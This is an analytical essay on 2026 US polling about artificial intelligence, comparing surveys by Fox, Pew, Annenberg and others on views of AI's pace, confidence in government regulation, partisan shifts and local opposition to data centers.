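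The remaining possibility is chance. Suppose the January poll included 120 voters under 30 and 280 aged 65 and older, which would be typical for a sample of 1,005. The margin of error for the gap between them would be about 10 points before accounting for weighting. A gap of 6 or 7 points could easily arise by chance, and the same is true of the December poll. Pew interviewed 723 adults under 30 and 1,290 aged 65 and older, which gives a margin of about 5 points for the gap. Pew could have missed a small difference by age but probably not a large one.

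The change of subject is the best-supported explanation, while the effect of mentioning China is plausible but untested. Fox could test the two separately by asking half of a sample about the use of AI and the other half about its development, and by omitting China from the trade-off question for half of those who get it. It would need a much larger sample of young voters to detect either effect.

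### How firm are these opinions?

The polls discussed here asked different things of different people, so their percentages are not readings of a single opinion.

| Poll, 2026 | Interviews | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23-26 | 1,005 registered voters, telephone and online | Pace of the use of AI | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
| YouGov, February 13-16 | 1,682 adult citizens, online | Trust in AI | 58% little or none, 35% a fair amount or a great deal |
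| Pew Research Center, February 17-23 | 5,119 adults, mostly online | Whether AI is advancing too quickly | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| Quinnipiac University, March 19-23 | 1,397 adults, telephone | Pace of AI development compared with expectations | 51% faster, 38% about as fast, 8% not as fast |
| Narrative Strategies, June 19-22 | 1,033 registered voters, online | Whether the US should move quickly or carefully | 68% carefully, 25% quickly, 7% not sure |

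There is good reason to think people would give different answers if the question or the circumstances changed a little. The drop in support for data centers at $5 a month and the effect of the name TrumpRx both suggest this. So do some results that seem to conflict, such as those of the Narrative Strategies poll, in which 55% of voters had a favorable view of AI and 37% an unfavorable one, yet 68% wanted the country to move carefully. Wanting care doesn't necessarily mean wanting less AI, and a campaign that presented slowing down as giving up useful tools might win over some of that 68%.

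Opinion can also change a great deal over a few years. In April 2023, according to FiftyPlusOne, 43% of Americans told the polling company Ipsos that the government should act to prevent job losses from AI, and 42% disagreed. By late January 2026, 72% agreed and 18% disagreed. This shift is weaker evidence that opinions are loosely held, because AI changed greatly in those years, and people who changed their minds in response may hold their new opinion quite firmly.

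Repeated polling suggests that views of AI have been stable. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about AI, the same as in the summer of 2023 and close to every reading in between. On the pace of AI, Pew in February and YouGov in July both found 63% saying "too quickly" and only 2% saying "too slowly". YouGov's February results on jobs and the economy had also hardly changed since September 2025.

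Quinnipiac's share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose 11 points in the year when Pew's measure barely moved. The two polls offered different answer choices. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, as 37% did in June, and people can become more worried without leaving that group. Quinnipiac had no balanced option. Its share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell from 38% to 34%, so part of the increase in pessimism probably came from people who hadn't had a view before.

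The polls agree most closely that more people think AI is moving too quickly than too slowly. In the Fox poll, about ten voters said "too quickly" for every one who said "too slowly", and in the Pew and YouGov polls the ratio was about thirty to one. A change in wording that moves a result by 15 points would not reverse leads this large, but it could easily determine whether a majority supports a particular way of slowing AI.

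Voters can also change their minds without changing the totals, for example if a tenth move from "too quickly" to "about the right pace" between two polls and another tenth move the other way. Fox can't detect this because it draws a new sample for each poll. Pew has a standing panel, so it could ask the same people about pace again and see how many give the same answer.

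## January 2026: why most voters doubted that Washington could regulate AI

In the January poll, 8% of registered voters had a great deal of confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, 28% had some, and 63% had not much or none at all, according to FiftyPlusOne. Most of the 36% counted as confident had only some confidence.

Fox News reports that the main groups in which more than half were confident included supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and very conservative voters (52%). The last two majorities are uncertain because the sample probably included about 230 Republican men, which gives a margin of error of more than 6 points, and probably fewer very conservative voters. Fox's list doesn't include Republicans as a whole, which suggests that no more than half of them were confident, even with a Republican in the White House.

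### Did confidence fall?

Fox had asked the same question in April 2023, when 39% were confident and 59% were not, and in June 2025, when Fox News reported 38% and 62%. Commentators disagreed about whether the January result showed a decline in confidence. Draeger, writing for RealClearPolling, said Americans "increasingly" believed the government would fail to regulate AI properly, and FiftyPlusOne also described confidence as falling, but Fox called the view "largely consistent since 2023".

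The margin of error for a change between two polls comes from a longer version of the formula for a single poll:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The share fell from 39% of 1,004 people in the earlier poll to 36% of 1,005 in the later one. The margin of error on that change is 4.2 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 1.

The 4-point rise in the share with little or no confidence mostly reflects the same change in answers as the fall in confidence, so it isn't separate evidence. Allowing for weighting would widen the margin of error for the fall to about 4.4 points with a design effect like Civiqs's, or 5.5 with one like Annenberg's.

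The apparent slow decline across the three readings, from 39% to 38% to 36%, could be due to chance. If opinion had not changed, three readings would fall in descending order about one time in six. Fox would need around 2,000 interviews in each poll for a 3-point drop to equal the margin of error for the change between two polls.

Fox's data neither establish a fall nor rule one out, so "largely consistent" is the safer description. A larger survey found growing doubt over a shorter period. Pew Research Center (2026) asked adults in February how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively. Sixty-seven percent answered "not too much" or "none", up from 62% in August 2024. If the earlier survey had a similar margin of error to the later one (±1.6 points), the margin for the change is about 2.3 points, so the 5-point rise is probably real. The share answering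 "none" rose from 21% to 26%, while "not too much" stayed at 41%.

### The parties changed places

Fox's total changed little, but confidence shifted by about 20 points in each party, in opposite directions. In April 2023, with Joe Biden as president, Fox News found that 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans were confident that the government could regulate AI properly. In June 2025, with Donald Trump as president, the figures were 30% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans.

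If each party made up 42% of voters in both polls, confident Democrats would have been 21% of all voters in 2023 (0.42 × 50) and confident Republicans 13% (0.42 × 31), for a total of 34%. In 2025 they would have been about 13% and 22%, which also total 34% when added before rounding. The total would therefore have stayed the same while confidence fell among Democrats and rose among Republicans. With about 420 people from each party in each poll, the margin of error for a change within one party is 6 or 7 points, so chance can't explain shifts of this size.

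Pew found a similar swap between 2024 and 2026, as the table shows. Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of that party.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate the use of AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate the use of AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
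| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Doubt about the government rose 20 points among Democrats but fell only 9 among Republicans, which is why Pew Research Center found an overall rise while Fox, comparing different years, found almost none.

Doubt about companies was 59% in both years, but the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12. This is harder to explain than the change in views of the government, because AI companies did not change leadership when Trump took office. Democrats may have come to see the companies as allies of the administration, or people's feelings about the government may affect their view of AI in general. Pew's results are consistent with either explanation.

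In 2026, 33% of adults had at least some confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, slightly more than the 25% who had at least some confidence in the government to regulate it. Since 67% doubted the government and 59% doubted companies, at least 26% must have doubted both.

### Three explanations for the doubt

Fox asked about confidence that the government would regulate AI "properly", so voters who expect weak rules and voters who expect stifling ones can both say they have little confidence. There are at least three explanations for the 63%, and they lead to different policies.

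#### People want rules but doubt the government's competence

In April 2023, a Fox News poll found that 76% of voters thought it was important for the federal government to regulate AI, while 59% had little or no confidence that it could. At least 35% must have held both views, which are consistent because a person can want the government to do something and doubt that it will do it well.

The best argument for this explanation is that AI is hard to regulate. The technology changes within months, legislation takes years, and most of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that make them. Some people Fox News interviewed in spring 2023 made similar arguments. Steven, of Los Angeles, asked, "How the hell do you regulate something we don't know yet?" Jim, also of Los Angeles, thought the people who write the laws were "way too old and way too out of touch". Gopal,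 an Austin resident who had worked with AI, worried about biased training data and said that "there has to be oversight", preferably from a mix of government and private regulators.

In the 2023 poll, 46% of voters familiar with AI were confident that the government could regulate it, compared with 33% of those who weren't familiar with it. This fits less well with the idea that voters doubted the government because they knew how hard AI is to regulate, since those who knew more about AI should then have doubted it more.

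The doubt may also have little to do with AI. In January 2026, Fox News found that 28% of voters approved of the job Congress was doing, almost the same as the 29% in April 2023. Voters who disapprove of Congress might also doubt its ability to regulate banks or food. Shaw, Fox's Republican pollster, allowed for both explanations in 2023 when he said the result "probably says something about opinion on the tech and opinion on our leaders".

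#### People distrust whoever holds the White House

Confidence in the federal agencies' ability to regulate AI rose 21 points in one party and fell 20 points in the other, so Democrats and Republicans changed places. The agencies' competence alone can't explain shifts in opposite directions, and the most obvious change over that period was the president.

Voters may have had reasons for this beyond party loyalty. Presidents choose the people who run agencies and can drop their predecessors' policies, so a question about the federal government's ability to regulate AI is partly a question about the president's choices. Democrats who wanted strict rules had reason to lose confidence when Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws, while Biden's departure could have reassured Republicans who feared that his officials would force political views on AI companies.

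Other surveys also found a partisan divide. According to The Next Web (2026), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew in March 2025 that they had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. In May 2026, CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that two-thirds of adults doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use, with Democrats and independents doubtful and Republicans divided.

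#### People would rather leave AI to industry, the states or the market

Some voters say they have no confidence in federal regulation because they don't want it. Joe, of San Antonio, told Fox in 2023 that "the less the government regulates, the better we are in all respects". A few weeks earlier, a Fort Worth resident told Fox News that the government should stay out because "they regulate too many things already", and a man named Brian said regulation would be "a big overreach".

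Doubts about officials' competence can also support a case against federal regulation. If officials don't understand AI, their rules may block useful products and miss the dangerous ones, and a bad federal rule applies everywhere. In this view, companies know their own systems better, customers can stop buying products that harm them, and states can try different rules and copy the ones that work. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, defended his state's power to regulate AI despite Trump's order. "We have a right to do this," he said, according to a headline in a Fox News newsletter in January 2026. A voter can be skeptical of Washington because they want states to regulate AI instead, or because they want nobody to regulate it.

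Most of the people in the earlier set of Fox interviews wanted the government to stay out of AI. In the Fox poll later that month, only about a quarter of voters did not think federal regulation was important. Street interviews are useful for learning what arguments people make, but not for measuring how many people agree with them.

### What other surveys say about each explanation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, about the right amount or too much to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 65% of adults said too little, 26% about the right amount and 8% too much. In June and July, the figures were 68%, 22% and 8%.

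This is strong evidence that most doubters do not want less regulation. Even among Republicans, 58% said "too little" in the summer and 9% said "too much". The Pew survey and the first Annenberg wave overlapped, and both covered all adults. If 67% doubted the government and 65% thought it had done too little, at least 32% held both views. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 44% would hold both. The actual share is probably larger, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to hold each view.

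The increase from 65% to 68% may be due to chance. Annenberg estimates the change at 2.5 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 7.2. Because 1,241 people took part in both waves, Annenberg could also measure how each person's answer changed. The average rise among them was 3.4 points, with a range from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1. This range is narrower because interviewing the same people again removes some of the chance variation that comes from drawing a new sample, but it still just includes zero.

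The Annenberg question doesn't separate doubts about the government's competence from distrust of the president. A Democrat who thinks Trump has done too little and a voter who thinks no administration would do enough would give the same answer. A 2024 Pew survey cited by Bevan helps a little, because it shows that most people already wanted more regulation before Trump returned to office. In that survey, 58% said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, and 21% said it had gone too far.

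#### Federal or state leadership

In the spring wave, Annenberg also asked who should take the lead on regulating AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15% chose state governments and 33% weren't sure. Among Democrats, 57% wanted federal leadership and 15% wanted the states to lead. Pew found in the same period that 74% of Democrats doubted the federal government could regulate AI effectively, so at least 31% must have both doubted it and wanted it to lead.

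This result counts heavily against the explanation that people doubt Washington mainly because they prefer the states. It fits both of the other explanations, since a person can want federal leadership from more capable officials or from a different president. But a third of adults, and 42% of those who had not used AI in the past month, had no answer. Annenberg also did not offer industry as a choice.

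In December, voters were split on whom they trusted most to regulate AI, with the tech industry narrowly ahead. In May, Fox instead asked about each body separately, in a poll in which most voters called federal action urgent. Balara (2026) reports in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that 54% thought the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility, while 51% said the same of the federal government and 39% of the states. These shares add up to well over 100%, so many voters wanted more than one of them involved. Support for industry involvement is therefore poor evidence that people want the government to stay out.

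People don't especially trust the industry either, as Pew's result on companies suggests. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports that in a 2026 poll, 52% of voters considered big tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% said the reverse. In 2019, 58% named government and 35% named tech companies.

#### How large a role for government?

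Ipsos (2026) asked a simpler question on January 27-28, just after Fox finished interviewing. Half of adults wanted government to have a major role in overseeing AI, 41% a minor role and 9% none.

| Role government should have in overseeing AI | April 2023 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 38% | 43% | 50% |
| Minor | 49% | 42% | 41% |
| None | 13% | 15% | 9% |

Ipsos recruits people online instead of drawing them at random from the whole population, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply. Ipsos gives a comparable range of ±5.1 points after allowing for weighting. If the 2023 survey had a similar range, a change of more than about 7 points would be hard to explain by sampling variation alone. The 12-point rise in support for a major role exceeds that threshold.

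Demand for oversight therefore grew while confidence in the government's ability to provide it stayed flat or fell. If low confidence mostly led people to want less government, demand should have fallen. The trend supports the view that people want rules but doubt the government's competence. It doesn't support the idea that distrust of the president makes people oppose government oversight, although without results by party it can't show what Democrats in particular wanted.

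Still, the same answers partly support people who want little government involvement, since half the country wanted a minor role or none. A "minor role" could mean anything from safety tests for new models to a website with advice for parents. On this evidence, FiftyPlusOne was right to describe people as only "slightly" in favor of government regulation. Annenberg found much stronger demand, probably because many people who want a minor role think the government hasn't done even that much.

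#### How much depends on the president?

In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center came closest to testing distrust of the president directly. It asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have regulated AI better or worse. Forty-two percent said better, 33% worse and 24% about the same. Seventy-three percent of Democrats said better, while 68% of Republicans said worse.

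Most people think it matters who is president, but less for AI than for other issues. Annenberg asked the same question about seven other issues, and on every one of them fewer people thought Harris would have done about the same. The share was 7% on immigration, 11% on the economy and 19% on the cost of prescription drugs. Some of the 24% who gave that answer on AI may have had no idea.

Pew's figures suggest that most people would doubt the government's ability to regulate AI even if their own party held the White House. Doubt averaged about 58% among people whose party held it (Democrats in 2024 and Republicans in 2026) and 72% among those whose party didn't.

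Fox's figures suggest a larger role for party than the other pollster's do. About half of Democrats in 2023 and half of Republicans in 2025 were confident, so these groups were evenly split, while a clear majority of voters overall had doubts. Survey mode may explain some of the difference between the two pollsters' results.

Independents' doubts are hard to explain by party alone. In June 2025, 25% of independents were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, a smaller share than among Democrats. Many independents disliked Trump, so distrust of the president could explain part of their doubt, but so could a low opinion of politicians generally.

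There is good evidence that both doubts about the government's competence and distrust of the president contributed to the lack of confidence, and many people probably had both. A preference for industry, the states or the market explains a smaller part of the 63%. The published results don't show how many people each explanation covers, because no pollster asked people why they lacked confidence, and the best evidence on each explanation comes from different samples.

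Annenberg could learn something about the reasons for this doubt from answers it already has. It asked the same 1,330 people whether the government had done too little and whether Harris would have done better. It could count those who answered "too little" and "about the same", since they are the most likely to doubt the government whoever is president. Fox could ask half of its next sample about "the federal government" and the other half about an independent agency of technical experts, then ask the doubters in both halves whether they expect rules that are too weak or too strict.

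## March to August 2026: specific harms, demand for rules and opposition to data centers

Fox asked voters about AI every month from March to July 2026. Its questions moved from the overall pace of AI to particular harms, such as lost jobs and privacy, then to remedies, and by summer to data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

### March: concern rises, but not about one's own job

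In its March 20-23 poll, Fox News (2026) found that 66% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned about AI. The 3-point rise since December could be chance. The 10-point rise since May 2023 is too large to be chance, though the addition of online interviews could account for some of it. The share who were *extremely* concerned hardly changed, from 32% in December to 31% in March.

AI tied with Iran getting a nuclear bomb for tenth place on a list of 13 worries, far below inflation (86%) and healthcare (81%). Most voters were concerned about AI, but it ranked second to last by the share who were extremely concerned. Slightly fewer voters were concerned about deportations by ICE (62%), though 39% were extremely concerned about them.

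People can say they are very concerned about every item on a list like Fox's. Making them choose between issues is a better measure of salience, or how much an issue matters to them compared with others. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey by the polling firm Echelon Insights, 1% of likely voters named AI as their top issue and 4% had it among their top two, compared with 29% and 46% for the cost of living.

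On jobs, 59% of voters told Fox that AI would eliminate more than it created over the next five years, 7% said it would create more, and 34% said it was too soon to say. The results in November were almost the same. But over a longer period, from April 2025 to March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of adults expecting fewer job opportunities rose 14 points. Perhaps most of that increase came before November. Fox's "too soon to say" answer may also have attracted people who leaned toward pessimism.

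Yet 69% of employed voters were not very or not at all concerned that AI could eliminate their own job within five years. The other 31% were extremely or very concerned, the same share as in November. November's figures had seemed inconsistent because 3 in 10 workers were worried but no group was above 26%. Fox probably based its group figures on everyone in a group, including people without jobs. In the March topline, the worried workers were 31% of employed voters but 17% of all voters, nearly half of whom don't have a job.

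Many workers may feel safe because AI has little to do with their work so far. Six in ten employed voters said learning to use AI was not important to their career, according to Fox News. Men under 45 were the most likely to call it important, at 48%. But a job can be at risk from AI even if the person doing it never needs to learn to use it.

About three weeks into a war with Iran, Fox also asked voters about the US military using autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with little or no human control. Sixty-three percent were uncomfortable with it. Republicans were more comfortable than Democrats (52% to 27%), but 93% of voters, including at least nine in ten in each party, said a human should have to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people.

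### April: what voters think AI hurts

In April, Fox News (2026) asked whether AI mostly helps, mostly hurts or doesn't make much difference for six things.

| Effect of AI on | Mostly helps | Mostly hurts | Not much difference | Helps minus hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's privacy | 13% | 63% | 23% | −50 |
| Job creation in the US | 21% | 56% | 21% | −35 |
| The nation's economy | 27% | 42% | 30% | −15 |
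| People's daily lives | 33% | 38% | 28% | −5 |
| Your life | 26% | 30% | 43% | −4 |
| US competitiveness with other countries | 38% | 32% | 29% | +6 |

The first three results are clearly negative. The last three are close to even, given a margin of error of about 5 points for the gap between "helps" and "hurts" in those rows. The lead for "helps" on competitiveness is barely larger than that margin, and would fall within it if weighting added much uncertainty.

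That one positive result also depends on the wording. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of June 16-July 19 in which adults expecting AI to have a negative effect on "U.S. competition with China" outnumbered those expecting a positive one by 38 points. Someone could easily think both that AI makes American companies more competitive and that it makes the rivalry with China more dangerous.

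The "your life" result looks worse than January's, when 26% of voters said AI had helped them personally and 20% said it had harmed them. In April, the share reporting help was the same and the share reporting harm was 10 points higher, too large a difference to be chance. But in January Fox asked what AI had done "so far", and in April it left those words out. Voters under 30 reported much more help than harm in January, yet in April more of them said "hurts" than "helps" on every item, including their own lives. The samples of young voters are small, but this shift is what one would expect if many of them had found AI useful and were worried about what came next.

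Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* that 43% of voters had a favorable opinion of AI and 54% an unfavorable one. Majorities of Republicans (53%) and of voters in households with incomes of $100,000 or more (54%) had a favorable opinion. Independents (64% unfavorable) were at least as negative as Democrats (61%), so Trump's promotion of AI does not fully explain why voters disliked it.

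### May: urgent rules from a government voters doubt

In the May poll, 40% of voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent. Fox News (2026) gives the total as 78% because of rounding. Its article describes this as urgency for the federal government to act, but the question said only "the government", and some voters may have been thinking of their state government. "Address" is also vague, since a voter who wanted Congress to override state AI laws could have called the matter urgent too.

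This demand is compatible with January's low confidence. In 2023, too, many voters wanted federal regulation but doubted the government's ability to provide it. If opinions didn't change between January and May, at least 41% of voters (78 + 63 − 100) both doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly and wanted it to address regulation urgently.

Another May question did name the federal government, and 85% of voters said it should have at least some responsibility for regulating AI. The other 15% wanted it to have little or none. Even if all of them were among January's doubters, that would leave 48% of voters who doubted the federal government and still wanted it involved. This agrees with Annenberg's finding that most adults thought the government had done too little.

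In Fox's May poll, 51% of voters had a great deal or some confidence in the federal government to detect and prevent fraud in welfare programs. In January, only 36% had that much confidence in it on AI, in a question with the same four answers. The gap is well outside the margin of error, and Trump's approval fell from 44% to 39% between the two polls, which should if anything have lowered confidence in May. A low opinion of Washington in general therefore can't be the whole explanation for the doubt about AI. Looking for fraud in programs the government already runs is more familiar work than regulating a technology that changes every few months.

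Fox then asked voters to choose what AI regulation should prioritize. Eighty percent chose "protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation", and 19% chose "promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public". The December question on careful development produced the same split, but the May result is more convincing because the May question mentioned a downside to being careful. The two downsides were not equally unpleasant, though, because slower innovation is abstract, while "risks to the public" sounds like something that could happen to the person answering.

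The age pattern reversed from December, when younger voters had been more likely to choose care. In May, 88% of voters 65 and older put protection first, compared with 66% of those under 30, according to Balara. That 22-point gap is too large to blame on small samples. Unlike the May question, the December question set care against staying ahead of China. The May result strengthens what had been only a plausible guess, that naming China made older voters more willing to choose speed. Younger voters may also have liked the word "innovation" more than "rapid advancement".

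Voters agreed much less on whether the United States should coordinate its AI rules with other countries, splitting about evenly between coordination (51%) and acting independently (49%). About 6 in 10 Democrats favored coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans opposed it. The 80% who put protection first must include many people who would not want an international agreement, which matters for any attempt to slow AI worldwide.

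### June: Big Tech, more daily use and voters' own words

In the June poll, more voters named Big Tech than big government as the greater threat to the country's future (52% to 47%), a reversal of the 2019 result. The 5-point lead in 2026 is within the margin of error, but the change since 2019 is far outside it. Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the shift. Very conservative voters still saw government as the greater threat, by 11 points, and Republicans as a whole were split.

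Chris Anderson, the Democratic pollster on Fox's team, told Fox News that voters were asking whether rapid growth had put too much power in institutions "largely outside of public accountability". But the poll question didn't mention AI, and seven years of arguments about social media, children and censorship may have changed people's minds as much as AI did.

Use of AI kept growing. Eighteen percent of voters used it every day, up from 11% in June 2025, with the largest increases among independents (13 points) and men (10 points). The share who said they never used it fell from 38% in June 2025 to 27% in December, then rose to 32% in June 2026. That rise is harder to interpret, because people who have used AI can't go back to never having used it. Some who tried a chatbot once or twice and gave up may now say "never", or the December sample may have contained too many users. It is safer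 to conclude that existing users were using AI more often than to conclude that nearly everyone was taking it up.

Fox also asked voters to describe their feelings about AI in their own words, as it had in 2023.

| What voters said about AI | 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovative or helpful | 7% | 14% |
| Afraid of it, or it is dangerous | 16% | 10% |
| Cautious or distrustful | 8% | 12% |

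Another 14% in 2026 called AI a bad idea. Voters generally sounded less frightened than three years earlier, although the share who told Fox they were extremely or very concerned rose 10 points between May 2023 and March 2026. Fear seems to have given way to a milder, more common unease. Someone who would once have mentioned killer robots might now say she is wary of AI and still answer "very concerned."

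In response to the open question, only 5% of voters mentioned jobs and 2% mentioned privacy or regulation. When asked directly about jobs and privacy in April, 56% had said AI mostly hurts job creation and 63% that it mostly hurts privacy. The small share who raised these harms unprompted is another sign that AI was not yet a pressing issue for most people.

### Data centers

In June, just 1% of voters mentioned data centers in their own words. When Fox asked directly, 67% opposed having them in their area, 43% strongly, and 32% were in favor. Balara (2026) reported in *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers* that in July opponents outnumbered supporters by 40 points, compared with 35 in June, and cited energy use, water use and pollution. The five-point change could be chance.

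Other pollsters got very different levels of opposition.

- Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports a July poll for Politico in which 41% opposed a data center within 3 miles of their home and 24% supported one.
- Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a June poll by the advisory firm Milltown Partners that found slightly more support for one near home (38%) than opposition (34%).
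- In May, RMG Research described data centers to voters as powering the internet used for remote work, telehealth and streaming. Napolitan News Service found that 49% then favored a new one in their community and 40% opposed it.

Wording explains part of this, since the RMG description listed only benefits and didn't mention AI. The answer options also matter. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a new data center, which 25% did, and still found 61% opposed and 14% in favor. Almost everyone in Fox's June poll took a side. Many people also have little knowledge or experience of data centers. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people said they knew a lot about them, and in the Milltown poll only 8% of opponents knew of one near their home.

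Despite these differences, three pollsters who repeated their own questions all found opposition growing quickly.

| Pollster | Earlier opposition | Later opposition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, adult citizens | 49% (February-March) | 61% (June-July) | +12 |
| Politico | 28% (January) | 41% (July) | +13 |
| Emerson, likely voters | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (July) | +21 |

The Emerson figures are from Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). In August, Udinmwen (2026) reported on a poll in which 69% of Americans opposed local AI data centers.

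In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, but the share expecting AI to be bad for the country over ten years was statistically unchanged (42% in the spring, 39% in the summer). This suggests that the opposition did not grow because people had become more negative about AI. Opponents' reasons also mostly concern the data centers themselves. According to The Washington Times (2026), half of the opponents in a Gallup poll published in May mentioned the strain on local resources, 22% quality of life, 20% the cost of living and only 14% negative views of AI. In the same poll, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant, compared with about 7 in 10 who opposed a data center.

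Milltown's results suggest that money and fairness matter too. Fortune (2026) reports that 67% of voters cited rising energy bills and 59% cited the idea that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. The second complaint is about AI as well as the data center, so objections to the two can't be completely separated.

Much of the opposition also appears conditional. In a July *National Tracking Poll* of 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group, 42% said data centers had benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules protecting residents. Twenty-nine percent wanted communities to limit construction, and 14% wanted them to support it. The sponsor favors regulation and the middle answer is easy to agree with, but the result fits Milltown's. In that poll, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centers and only 34% opposed one near home, so at least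 15% of voters wanted a pause without opposing a local project.

Most respondents put local resources ahead of competition with China when pollsters asked them to weigh the two. In a June survey described in The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 54% said data centers were not worth the strain on local resources, and 29% called them important for competing with China. In August, 68% told The Center Square that communities should be able to limit data centers that strain those resources, while 22% said they should accept the trade-offs. The August question assumed that a strain existed, so the results tell us little about opinion on data centers that pay for their own power and water.

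Democrats opposed data centers more than Republicans did in every poll that reported results for both. Long and Blaeser (2026) reported in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* that views had become more partisan in six months. In the POLITICO poll, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Trump's opposed a data center nearby. But Annenberg found majorities against local data centers among Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%).

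The polls differ on how opposition varies with age. In Fox's June poll, voters 65 and older were more opposed than those under 30, but Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30 (70%, compared with 57% of those 65 and older). Both polls included fairly few young people, so neither pattern is reliable.

Politicians had begun to respond by August. Annenberg notes that New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers. Udinmwen describes a bill from Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, an early supporter of data centers, that would make data center operators cover added electricity and water costs. Daron Shaw, Fox's Republican pollster, called opposing data centers "a short-term win" for politicians and warned that attitudes to AI and its regulation were still changing.

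### Why use and worry rose together

Between 2023 and 2026, voters used AI more and worried about it more. Users and worriers may be mostly different people, with users growing comfortable while everyone else becomes more alarmed. Or people who like AI may still worry about what it will do to society and who will control it.

There is good evidence that AI users worry less about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after Annenberg accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Having heard a lot about AI made no difference once Annenberg accounted for use. Fox's results fit this pattern, since concern rose most by March among women, voters without a college degree, Democrats and liberals, while the growth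 in daily use by June came mainly from men and independents.

But this can't explain why worry rose nationally. If 10% of adults went from not using AI to using it heavily, and adopted heavy users' opinions, the share expecting harm would fall by 2.5 points by Annenberg's figures (10% of the difference between 54% and 29%). More use should therefore have slightly reduced worry, so something else must have raised it by more than that. It is also unclear how much using AI changes people's views, since people who already like it are more likely to use it.

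The second explanation accounts better for people who do both. In April, voters were about evenly divided on whether AI helped or hurt their own lives, but strongly negative about its effect on jobs and privacy. In June, 79% said they controlled the technology in their lives and 20% said it controlled them, about the same as nearly 30 years earlier. Yet about half saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country. Annenberg asked about AI's possible effect in 13 areas, and only medical research had a positive net score (+41). Privacy had the lowest (−63), followed by children's safety online (−50) and jobs (−46). Matt Levendusky, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who worked on the survey, said that heavy users' optimism "disappears" when the subject is privacy, jobs or a nearby data center.

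However, worries about the tool and worries about society aren't sharply separate. A person who worries about privacy may be worried about the tool itself, for example about the questions she has typed into a chatbot.

Data centers provide a further test because they can affect people nearby whether or not those people use AI. The two best surveys disagree about how many AI users oppose them. Annenberg found similar opposition among non-users (64%), light users (60%) and heavy users (60%), and people's use in the spring didn't predict their opposition in the summer. Fox found that 54% of voters who used AI at least weekly favored data centers in their area, so at most 46% were opposed. Chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large. Annenberg's middle option can't explain it either, because that option should have reduced opposition. Annenberg's survey has the advantage that it interviewed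 many of the same people twice, but Fox's result is a reason not to treat the question as settled.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Use of AI helps predict who worries most, but concerns about jobs, privacy and corporate power explain why so many users worry anyway. Those concerns also explain the rise better than use does.

### A poll that found most voters favorable

In a July HarrisX poll, 56% of voters had a favorable view of AI and 36% an unfavorable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, New York Post). Fox's April result was nearly the opposite, with 43% favorable and 54% unfavorable.

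The samples don't obviously explain the 13-point gap in favorable views. Both firms surveyed registered voters, and HarrisX interviewed 2,011, twice as many as Fox. The margin of error for the difference between the two polls is about 4 points.

A change of opinion between April and July is not a good explanation either. Annenberg found that views of AI's effect on the country were steady into July, and Marquette Law School (2026) found in a July 22-29 poll that people still tended to think AI was bad for society.

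Survey mode is the most likely cause. Fox samples voters at random and interviews most of them by telephone. HarrisX doesn't state the mode of its July poll in its summary, but for a survey that spring, *Forbes Tracking 5.6.2026* (2026), it recruited from panels of people who sign up to take surveys and did four fifths of the interviews online. Panel members probably use AI more than the average voter, and people who use AI like it more than those who don't. Narrative Strategies also recruited online, and its June result (55% to 37%) was almost the same as HarrisX's.

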